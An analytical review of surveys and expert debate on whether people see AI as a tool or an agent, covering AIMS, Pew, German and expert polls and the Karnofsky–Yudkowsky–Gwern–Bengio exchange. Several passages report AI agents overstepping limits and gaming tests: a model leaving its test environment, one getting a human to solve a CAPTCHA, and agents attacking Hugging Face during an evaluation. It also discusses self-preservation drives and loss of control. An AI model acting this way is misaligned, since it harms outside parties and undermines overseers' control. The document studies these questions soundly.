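One survey did separate them. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which an American nonprofit called the Sentience Institute runs, has tracked opinion in the United States since 2021. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which presents answers from 3,500 people in 2021 and 2023, respondents attributed more mind to AI in 2021 than the researchers had predicted, and more again in 2023. In one part of the survey, from May to July 2023, the Sentience Institute asked 1,099 people how far current large language models had each of fourteen capacities. The ratings formed three groups. The loadings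 for seven of the capacities show how closely each went with each group:

| Capacity | Thinking and relating | Self-direction | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 0.79 | 0.21 | -0.31 |
| Maintaining human-safe goals | 0.87 | -0.12 | 0.11 |
| Self-awareness | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Deciding their own goals | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Having their own motivations | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
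| Seeking power | -0.11 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Having feelings | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

A respondent who thought language models were good at analysis did not necessarily think they decided their own goals. "Maintaining human-safe goals" is grouped with thinking, far from "deciding their own goals". People seem to regard sticking to goals that suit humans as a matter of competence or good behaviour, and choosing goals as a matter of independence. A survey that asked only whether AI "has goals" would mix up the two. The loadings do not show how high the ratings were, so we cannot use them to estimate how many people believed that language models set their own goals.

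*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) also distinguishes between the experience that people attribute to language models, such as emotions and consciousness, and intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. People who give a program a high score for planning may therefore be expressing admiration for its abilities, much like the Canadians who agreed that there was almost no limit to what computers could do.

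A rating may not reflect a considered belief. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a systematic review that found people consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledged did not have them. They did so most reliably when the system produced language and responded to what they did. Someone who says a chatbot "wants" to help may just find this the easiest way to talk about it, as people do when they say a car "refuses" to start.

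### A rational decision-maker

Lay people think AI would base its decisions on reason rather than feeling. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports three experiments with participants recruited online through Prolific or similar services. In the first, 100 people rated either AI or "a typical person" on a scale from 1 (decisions based on feeling) to 9 (decisions based on reason). The average was 8.4 for AI and 4.3 for a person.

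That scale makes people trade reason off against feeling, so in the second experiment 101 people rated the two separately, for AI and for a typical person. They thought that AI relied far more on reason, by 5.8 points on the nine-point scales, and that people relied more on feeling, by 1.7 points.

Neither experiment could show whether people think AI makes decisions at all, because the questions were worded as if it does. Someone who believes a chatbot fetches answers from a database could still have chosen 9 for reason, because fetching involves no feeling. The result therefore shows what kind of agent people imagine when a researcher asks them to treat AI as one.

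The third experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers that seem unfair. Participants who thought they were playing against an AI came closer to the money-only strategy than those who thought they were playing against a human, and a statistical analysis linked the difference to their belief that AI is rational.

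The paper's explanation is that people become more rational when they face a rational opponent. But refusing an unfair offer is also a way to punish whoever made it, and there is little point in punishing something that meant no insult and cannot learn from the punishment. A participant who saw the AI as a mere tool would have had as good a reason to accept the offer as one who saw it as a rational opponent.

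*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* also cites earlier research on whether people believe that machines act by themselves. Huang and Chen found in 2019 that people appreciated robots' work less, even work as admirable as disaster rescue, because they tended to believe that robots lacked autonomy.

### How many people are not sure

The best figures on indecision come from questions about sentience (the capacity to have feelings and other experiences) rather than agency. The AIMS survey has separate questions on whether sentient AI exists and whether it is possible. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports how 1,099 Americans answered them in November and December 2024. The polling company Ipsos and other panels recruited these respondents to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income.

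| Belief | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Sentient robots or AIs are possible | 35% | 25% | 40% |

At least 18% of the sample must have thought that sentient AI was possible without being convinced that any exists. About two in five were not sure, and this was the most common answer to the question of what is possible. Of everyone in the sample, 35% thought that sentient AI was possible, but the figure rises to 58% if those who were not sure are left out. AIMS's figures for yes-or-no questions include people who were not sure, but its figures for agreement with a statement leave out anyone who had no opinion.

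Asking people when AI will become sentient can hide their uncertainty about whether it could. The AIMS question begins "If you had to guess, how many years from now", and in 2023 the median answer was five years. People who were unsure whether sentient AI was even possible could still give a number, so this result does not show that most Americans confidently expected sentient AI by 2028.

### The effect of the wording

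Two survey questions from 2023, also about sentience, show how much wording can matter. According to the Sentience Institute, 20% of Americans thought that some AIs were already sentient, but only 10% thought that ChatGPT was. Someone can consistently believe both. "Some AIs" may bring to mind a secret laboratory project or a robot from the news, while ChatGPT is a particular product that the respondent may have used to write an email. I expect that more people would likewise agree that "some AIs" set their own goals than that ChatGPT does.

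A lower threshold can produce a larger difference. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* announced a study by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming with a headline saying that most people answer yes. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review of research on consciousness, reports the American evidence more precisely. Most participants attributed "at least some form" of subjective experience to language models, and those more familiar with AI attributed more. This standard is much easier to meet than a "yes" in AIMS. Someone who suspects that ChatGPT might have faint subjective experience would count towards the majority, but would probably have answered "not sure" or even "no" in AIMS.

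The format of a question can change whether public belief seems to be growing. Between 2021 and 2023, AIMS respondents gave AI higher ratings for mental capacities, but the Sentience Institute reports that the share who believed current AIs were sentient stayed about the same. The 17% in late 2024 is not clearly different from the 20% in 2023, since each survey has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

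Other questions assume that AI is an agent. The AIMS researchers measure people's experience with AI by asking how often they interact with devices "that respond to you and that can choose their own behavior". Someone who talks to a chatbot every day but thinks it makes no choices has no good answer. If she says "never", the researchers will underestimate her experience, but answering "daily" would seem to concede that the chatbot makes choices.

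### Who answers

Much of this research relies on Prolific, whose users are unusual. Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,510 of them in late 2024, using the site's representative-sample option, and compared them with the Ipsos sample. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Sixty-four percent of the Prolific users had talked to a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. They were less likely to think sentient AIs exist (11%, compared with 17%) and slightly more likely to think they are possible (41%, compared with 35%). Fewer of them were unsure on either question. Differences in age, income, politics and exposure to AI did not reliably account for the gap, so adjusting for those factors would not reliably remove it.

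Cheng and colleagues checked that their sample matched the population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. Given this comparison, that may not be enough, and people who rarely go online could use quite different metaphors. The rise in human-like metaphors is somewhat more reliable than the percentages for individual categories, because the researchers recruited from the same site throughout.

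Familiarity with AI does not consistently raise or lower how much mind people attribute to it. The Prolific users knew AI better than the Ipsos sample did and attributed less mind to it. But the statistical comparison of the two samples implies that people who read and watched more about AI tended to attribute more mind to it, which fits the review's finding about familiarity. The exposure measure covered films and comics as well as news and academic papers, so it is a poor guide to what people know about how AI works.

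There is much less evidence here from other countries. Cheng and colleagues say their focus on the United States is a key limitation, and the University of Waterloo lists other countries and cultures among the subjects for future research. A 2021 survey by Jonsson and de Luca Tena, cited in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, found that a majority of Europeans supported replacing members of national parliaments with algorithms, including 60% of those aged 25 to 34. These people were evidently willing to hand over decisions, but some may have thought of the algorithm as an impartial instrument and others as a wise ruler. Researchers could compare Europe fairly with America or India only if they asked the same question in each place and translated words such as "sentient" without changing their meaning.

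### What people have just heard

A short video can also change people's answers. In November 2024, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment with 470 American adults, after screening out people with specialised knowledge of AI or computer science. Participants watched either no video or one of three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and a basic account of how the models learn from data, but they differed in the remaining part. One explained how the models generate text, another described the tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as potential companions with agency and intentions. The design was inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour: by physical causes, by purpose, or by beliefs and desires.

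Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities. Those who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The researchers found the same thing nine months later in a second experiment with 604 people. The videos about machines and tools affected how much people trusted the models and how they felt about them, but not how they rated the models' mental capacities.

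The companion video described the models as having intentions, and participants then answered questions about intentions, so some may have repeated what they had just heard. They may not have believed it a week later. But opinion polls have the same problem, since respondents may have just seen an advertisement for a friendly chatbot or a news item about a dangerous one.

The tool video may have had no effect on the ratings because people already thought of language models as tools, or because knowing what a thing is for doesn't tell them whether it has a mind. It is harder to explain why the machine video had no effect. Lay people who watched its mechanistic explanation of how language models produce text attributed about as much mind to the models as people who saw no video. If technical knowledge makes experts less inclined to attribute a mind to AI, five minutes of explanation is not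 enough to produce that effect in lay people.

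## How experts divide over tools and agents

Even after years of training, experts disagree about whether AI systems will have goals of their own, how much that matters, and whether anyone should build such systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that they also disagree about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

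*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked 111 AI experts whether future AI systems will be tools. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.) Field emailed 1,090 people who had at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or had published a peer-reviewed paper. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

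Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had held with AI experts, using the language model Claude to pick out the main objections to worrying about AI. These five matter most here:

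| Statement | Agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
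| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

(The abstract gives the last figure as 78%.) The whole sample averaged 3.06 on the statement about tools, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Safety researchers differed from everyone else much more about whether people could turn AI off and how large the risk is than about whether AI will have drives of its own. An academic and a safety researcher may therefore expect similar machines but disagree about whether people could turn them off. However, every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them.

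Field then drew a network that linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and would have arisen by chance less than 5% of the time. That is a low bar, since at a correlation of 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The answers formed two clusters. One, which Field called "AI as a controllable tool", contains the beliefs that future AIs will be tools without goals, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. People who held these beliefs tended to know less about AI safety and to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists.

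The other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", contains the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Experts who held these beliefs tended to know more about AI safety and often worked in it. Field describes them as seeing future AIs more like a species than a tool.

These are clusters of beliefs. Field did not sort the respondents into them, so we don't know how many experts belong to each, and many must have held beliefs from both. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% agreed with both. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% expected future AIs to be tools without goals and still wanted researchers to be concerned. They may have been thinking of what people would do with the tools. One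 respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

The wording also makes the 37% a poor estimate, possibly too high, of how many experts think AI will never be agentic. An expert could agree that AI systems will have no goals of "their own" and still expect them to work for months towards goals that customers gave them.

### Knowing the arguments and believing them

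One of the safety concepts in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system running a shipping company and one searching for new drugs would both do better with more computing power, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the idea to papers by Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, and says that most of the proposed intermediate goals are forms of seeking power. An agent that plans well would pursue them in service of almost any final goal, even if nobody built in a desire to survive, which is why some researchers worry about agents with harmless-sounding tasks.

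In Field's results, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. His abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. The experts who knew it were less likely to say that future AIs will be tools without goals (29%, compared with 41% of the others), but with only about 23 people in the smaller group, that gap could easily be due to chance. The result for scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, is firmer. Of the experts who knew that concept, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

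Field concludes that experts' scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who think the worry is silly have little reason to read about it. Career choice could produce the same pattern, because safety researchers learn safety terms at work and many of them chose that work because they were worried. If all seven safety researchers knew the term "scalable oversight", they made up more than a quarter of those who did, and Field does not report the correlations without them.

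The survey included an experiment to test whether reading a short text would change respondents' views. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts: a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the problem of AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims people want it to), an essay by Bill Joy that warns mostly about other technologies, a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts did not raise concern more than the WIRED article did.

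This is weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity causes low concern, because only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. Nobody checked whether the readers had learned anything. A better experiment would teach a large group of engineers what instrumental convergence is, test whether they understood it, and ask their opinions some months later. Half of the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most barely knew the term for the theory that predicts them, so people evidently don't need the term to expect such drives.

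The 77% may be too high for machine-learning researchers as a whole, because people who already care about AI safety were probably more likely to answer an email about it, and Field recruited some safety researchers deliberately. The disagreement is probably real, though, since a sample that leaned towards concern still contained many people who thought the concern overblown.

### Software that only makes suggestions

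The argument for instrumental convergence assumes a system that has goals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that nobody had shown why AI needed to have goals. He was writing in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an essay about a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay was so long that a reader who found the discussion hard to follow reposted the part about tools separately, as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

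His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver. He argued that an advanced AI could work in the same way. Both a tool and an agent would first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, such as the number of patients cured. The agent would then carry out that action, while the tool would display it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, and leave the decision to a person. The tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it would not be programmed to increase the quantity. Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of advanced AI, since nearly all software could already run as a tool and usually did.

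Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the display was the hard part. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue advises you to move a pawn, and you ask why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves, so the program has to select something you can understand. If it selects the explanation that will have the best effect on you, it is already acting on the world by influencing a person. Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions. He argued that people notice the programs that do and forget the ones that act without approval, such as those that reallocate a computer's memory, adjust a car's fuel mixture, or buy and sell stocks within microseconds.

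I think Yudkowsky's reply weakens Karnofsky's claim about safety more than it weakens the distinction between tools and agents. If a tool proposes a terrible plan, someone still has to carry it out, and that person can refuse. But being able to refuse protects people less when they stop checking the plans. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or have to keep up with competitors. A tool as Karnofsky describes it might prevent active loss of control, but following its advice could still lead to passive loss of control.

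### The pressure to build agents

Even if tools are safer, people may not be content with them. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools in the market and will also be more intelligent. (The "want" in the title is a figure of speech. The people who buy and build the systems do the wanting.)

The economic argument is that a person who approves every step slows the work down. If a human trader accounts for half the time that a trading firm takes to make each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. The person may also make the decisions worse. In "advanced chess", where people and chess programs play as teams, human players at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that people who ask Google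 Maps for directions really want to be at their destination.

A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay described the same pressure on a small scale. Once this person had written a program that reliably gave the right answer, the next step was to let it act on the answer with as little human input as possible. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool itself could recommend this step. If someone asks a powerful tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent.

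On intelligence, Gwern argues that choosing actions helps a system learn and think. Such a system can decide which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent learns when not to act. The argument also does not show that the difference will be large. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting text that people had written, without taking actions, and Gwern calls learning by trial and reward a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

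The economic argument implies that companies will try to sell agents if everyone would rather buy them, but governments sometimes prevent companies from selling what people want. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow agents down, but insists that the pressure to build them will never go away. Karnofsky had already considered a version of the economic argument, that somebody would build an agent to get ahead of rivals. He replied that such a person would be too rushed to use any safety research, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

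A stronger argument on the agent side is that developers cannot choose to build a tool even if they want one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that systems become more driven as engineers train them to be more effective. It cites a model from OpenAI that left its test environment to repair a broken test, and another that devised a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. In both cases people had given the model its task, but it chose a means that its developers had not suggested. These examples are good evidence that a system can be resourceful without anyone planning it, but they don't show that it had acquired aims of its own. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats it as an open question whether a sufficiently capable AI system must be an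 agent.

### AI services and normal technology

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested that the whole debate rested on the wrong picture of advanced AI. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems, each doing a limited job such as designing a circuit, checking the design or improving another service. Together they could do anything a single superhuman agent could, much as a factory can make a car though no single machine in it can. None of these systems would need a lasting goal in the wider world.

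Some services could be agents in the sense used here, since a system may have to plan in order to do its job, but Drexler says they would stop when the job was done. He doesn't think his model makes dangerous agents impossible. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted. The post also gives the best reply to his model, which is that anyone with the components could probably assemble a harmful agent from them. But it adds that much the same is true of any method of building capable AI, so this is hardly a reason to prefer another approach.

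Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, place the limits outside the AI system. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity, and their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that AI does good and harm when people put it to use, which gives companies, professions, courts and governments many opportunities to shape the outcome. They also think people can control AI without aligning it, by restricting what a system can do so that it causes little harm even if it pursues the wrong aims. They say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

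This essay does not depend on AI being a passive instrument, though people often place it on the tool side. A system needs to be controlled only if it can do something by itself. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers from Narayanan's comments that he expects AI to reach something like AGI over a few decades and to take over much of what people do. The author imagines machines like C-3PO from *Star Wars*, about as harmless as a person, and thinks "normal" is the wrong word for them. On that reading, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect agents, and disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about how hard agents will be to manage.

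*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the essay's claims, including the claim that control is enough. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. The difficulty with relying on control is easiest to see where people use AI because it is faster than they are. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, gives the example of a driverless taxi. A passenger could not specify every movement in advance, and there is no time to consult anyone before the car swerves, so whoever uses it gives up some control. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the car still has brakes, a speed limit and an insurer. That answer is reasonable for cars but less reassuring for a system that can get around restrictions its operators thought were secure.

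### Harari and Margaryan

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who does not build or research AI, has brought the agent view to a much larger audience. "AI is not a tool, it is an agent," he said on *The Daily Show*, adding that it was the first technology that could make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and that it might take power away from people. In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School who studies digitalisation, calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant.

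Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines are "currently not capable" of this. Her criteria match the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency. She describes views of AI as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool. She thinks that calling AI a collaborator treats a person and an artefact as equals, and that talk of machines taking power obscures the role of the people who design and control them.

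Much of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. Harari calls AI an agent because it makes decisions, which is roughly how this report uses the term. Margaryan requires an agent to have something close to a human mind. A program that works on software for two days could therefore be an agent by his definition and a tool by hers, even if both are right about what it does.

They do disagree about power, and each is partly right. Harari exaggerates when he says that AI is the first technology to make decisions, since trading programs made decisions years before ChatGPT. Margaryan is right that a company is behind the system and would benefit if everyone forgot that. But designers can also lose power if they can't predict what their system will do, and her definition does not help with that problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the objection that software cannot have goals "an old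 reflex". It recommends Daniel Dennett's approach of treating a system as having goals and beliefs when that predicts its behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether an AI agent will delete their files can use this approach without deciding whether the agent reflects on itself.

### Cannot and should not

Margaryan says that AI is not an agent and that it should remain firmly under human control. The second claim is a recommendation, and it would have little purpose if AI could only ever be a tool. One of Field's respondents made only the factual claim, writing that current language models are "non-agential" and have no motivations or objectives of their own. That could be true of models in 2025 but not of later ones.

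In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and his colleagues argue that AI systems are becoming agents and that developers should therefore build something else. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Since several theories may fit the same data, its answers would be probabilities. It would have no goals in the world and would not remember any plans of its own from one question to the next.

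Bengio's proposal is close to Karnofsky's, but Bengio expects that developers would have to design AI to work this way, rather than getting it by default. He also suggests using the Scientist AI as a check on agents where they already exist. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the software would block the action if the probability was too high. Gwern's argument applies here, because a company that waits for this check, or does without agents, may lose to one that does neither. Yudkowsky's point about explanations also applies, because people will act on what a Scientist AI tells them. Bengio's answer is to train it to give accurate probabilities regardless of what people do with them, though it would be hard to verify that the training had worked.

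Others have recommended restricting agents and encouraging tools. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people will make agents anyway. It adds that building agents early may be safer, because if language models keep getting better at planning while agents lag behind, the first capable agents will have excellent plans available to them. This only follows if a ban can't work, and many of the people who say that AI should not be an agent hope that a ban can.

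Surveys can easily confuse the two claims. *Will Agents Replace Us?* (Balic, 2025) surveyed 130 people, mostly through an online event about programming with AI run by the publisher O'Reilly. Balic did not check what they did for a living, so some may not have been experts. Seventy-three percent said that humans should have the final authority over decisions. A programmer could choose that answer because they see AI as only a tool, or because they see it as an agent that needs watching. On a separate question, 38% were willing to give up some control for a large gain in efficiency, so even people who want humans to have the final authority may not want that for every decision.

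### What the systems of 2026 have tested

AI has changed enough since 2012 to test a few of these experts' predictions. Karnofsky was wrong to expect that AI would mostly remain a tool, since companies now sell systems that work for hours on a goal. He was right that developers can often separate proposing an action from carrying it out, as they do when they let users decide whether a programming agent must ask for approval. But experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval much more often than new users do, which supports Gwern.

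Gwern's argument about intelligence also has some support, since chatbots that search the web or run code can answer questions they would otherwise get wrong. But this only shows that a model does better when it can act than when it can't, not that it does better than the best system someone could build with no agency.

The claim that AI can only follow step-by-step instructions has failed. The claim that its goals always come from a person has been harder to defend since July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to *Math for AI safety*, hundreds of agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, which no human had supplied. People had set the original task, however, because the agents were taking part in an OpenAI test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026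 that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack was therefore probably a means to an end that people had given them. Instrumental convergence describes this sort of behaviour, in which an agent chooses an intermediate goal that its developers would have forbidden. One incident cannot show that the tendency is general or that it includes self-preservation.

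The same incident challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks materialise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, because these agents caused harm outside the company during a test. One could reply that giving an agent a way to reach the internet is already a kind of deployment, or that better containment would have prevented the harm. Both replies are fair, but they make control seem harder than the essay suggests.

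Behaviour of this kind cannot settle whether a system has the forethought and self-reflection that Margaryan requires, because she and her opponents could watch the same agent and describe it differently. The success of agents does not count against Bengio either, since he expected them to work and is worried for that reason. To test his proposal, somebody would have to build a Scientist AI and compare its answers with those of an agent that cost about as much to train.

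## Whether lay people accept AI agency more readily than experts

In Field's survey, 37% of AI experts agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Field did not put that statement to lay people, so his figure cannot show whether they are less sceptical about AI agency than experts.

In one observer's informal account of conversations about the dangers of AI, mostly with people in India, those who knew little about the technical details seemed more willing than academics to accept that AI could be agentic. The observer suggested that technical knowledge clashes with an unspoken dualism about living things, while lay people defer to a view that sounds convincing. Still, most people in these conversations seemed to regard AI systems as passive tools, and felt sure that they could not soon become agentic in the way that humans or animals are.

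Nobody counted the answers in these conversations. Such conversations are a good source of hypotheses but a poor way to compare groups, because the person holding them chooses whom to talk to and probably remembers the surprising answers best. Academics may also enjoy arguing more than other people do, which would make them sound more resistant to the idea of AI agency than they are.

### Most people, and most academics

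The observation is that most people see AI as a passive tool, but that people without technical knowledge are the ones who accept that it could be an agent. This seems contradictory, because most people have no technical knowledge.

Most lay people can see AI as only a tool while lay people are still more likely than academics to accept that it could become agentic. For example, if 40% of the public and 25% of academics accepted this (both figures are invented), the public would be the more accepting group, even though 60% of them would still see only a tool.

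In the Ipsos sample of late 2024, fewer than half of Americans accepted that sentient AI was possible, and fewer than half rejected the idea, because some were not sure. If opinion about agency divides in a similar way, the observation that most people are firmly convinced that AI cannot become agentic is wrong about the public, even if it is right about academics.

The observation's phrase "in the way that humans or animals are" also sets a stricter standard for AI than choosing its own steps towards a goal, and the word "soon" turns a question about what is possible into a forecast.

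### AI that thinks on its own

The best samples come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, surveyed between August and October. Pew had recruited the adults from randomly chosen home addresses, and weighted their answers to represent the country. It found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so some of the experts may never have trained a model.

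The survey question closest to agency was whether AI will think on its own within the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that 40% of the public expected this, while 48% of the experts said it was unlikely. The difference between these figures isn't meaningful, because one counts people who expected it and the other counts people who doubted it. But Pew describes the experts as more sceptical.

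The experts had more doubts than the public about whether AI would think independently, but they expected it to be more useful and were more willing to let it make decisions. Seventy-four percent of them thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive over the same period, compared with 17% of the public. About half expected that they would one day trust AI to make important decisions for them, compared with 13% of the public. These results fit the observation fairly well, since a person can expect a great deal from something they regard as a tool.

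This is not a direct test, though, because "thinking on its own" could mean being conscious, reasoning without help, or forming aims that nobody supplied. A lay person who had watched a chatbot solve a problem might have said that AI could do this already. An engineer might have taken the phrase to mean something like a human mind and called it unlikely, while still expecting programs that work unsupervised for days. The question also covered only the next 20 years, so an expert who expected independent thought in 2060 should have called it unlikely.

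### Consciousness, control and morals in ten years' time

A German survey used a wider range of questions. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will be or do in ten years. They rated, among other things, how likely each development was, on a six-point scale that the researchers converted to run from -100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen). Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, a report on the study for the psychology news site PsyPost, dates the answers to early 2023, just after ChatGPT made AI front-page news.

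These are the average ratings of likelihood for the statements closest to agency:

| In ten years, AI... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| has its own consciousness | -51.7 | -10.7 |
| considers humans as a threat | -46.7 | -11.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | -24.2 | +18.1 |
| is always subordinate to us in working life | -15.3 | -4.7 |
| acts according to moral concepts | +11.1 | -32.1 |
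| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +56.9 | +33.6 |

The numbers are ratings, not percentages of people. A rating of +18.1 means the public leaned slightly towards expecting AI to escape human control, though some of them must have leaned the other way.

The first three rows support the observation. They are more striking because the experts' ratings were higher on average over the whole list, at 25.2 compared with 12.7 for the public. The public gave higher ratings than the experts on consciousness, hostility and loss of control.

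Experts rated the statements in the last two rows as more likely than lay people did. One of these, the statement about independent decisions, is the closest of the six to the definition of an agent used here, and the gap on it was 23 points. But only about 25 experts and 230 lay people rated each statement, and given how widely answers varied across the survey, a gap of less than about 28 points could easily be due to chance. The gaps on consciousness, threat, control and morals are all larger than 28 points.

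The result for morals is hard to explain if the public simply credits AI with more of a mind than experts do. A system that acts according to moral concepts needs at least as much of a mind as one that considers humans a threat, yet the public thought the first less likely than the experts did and the second more likely. The experts also rated humorous AI as far more likely (+44.4, compared with -18.0 for the public). Some of the ratings may therefore reflect how people feel about AI, with the public expecting more of the unpleasant developments and the experts more of the pleasant ones. Brauner and colleagues say that quick ratings of imaginary futures capture emotional reactions more than careful thought.

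Indecision could also produce part of the pattern. The public's average ratings covered a narrower range than the experts'. The scale had no middle option, so people with no idea had to lean one way or the other. If many of them chose more or less at random, their ratings would average near zero. On consciousness, a public that was mostly guessing would then look more accepting than experts who firmly rejected the idea, though the public's average of -10.7 still leans towards "will not happen". Guessing cannot explain the public's +18.1 for loss of control, because the experts' rating is on the other side of zero.

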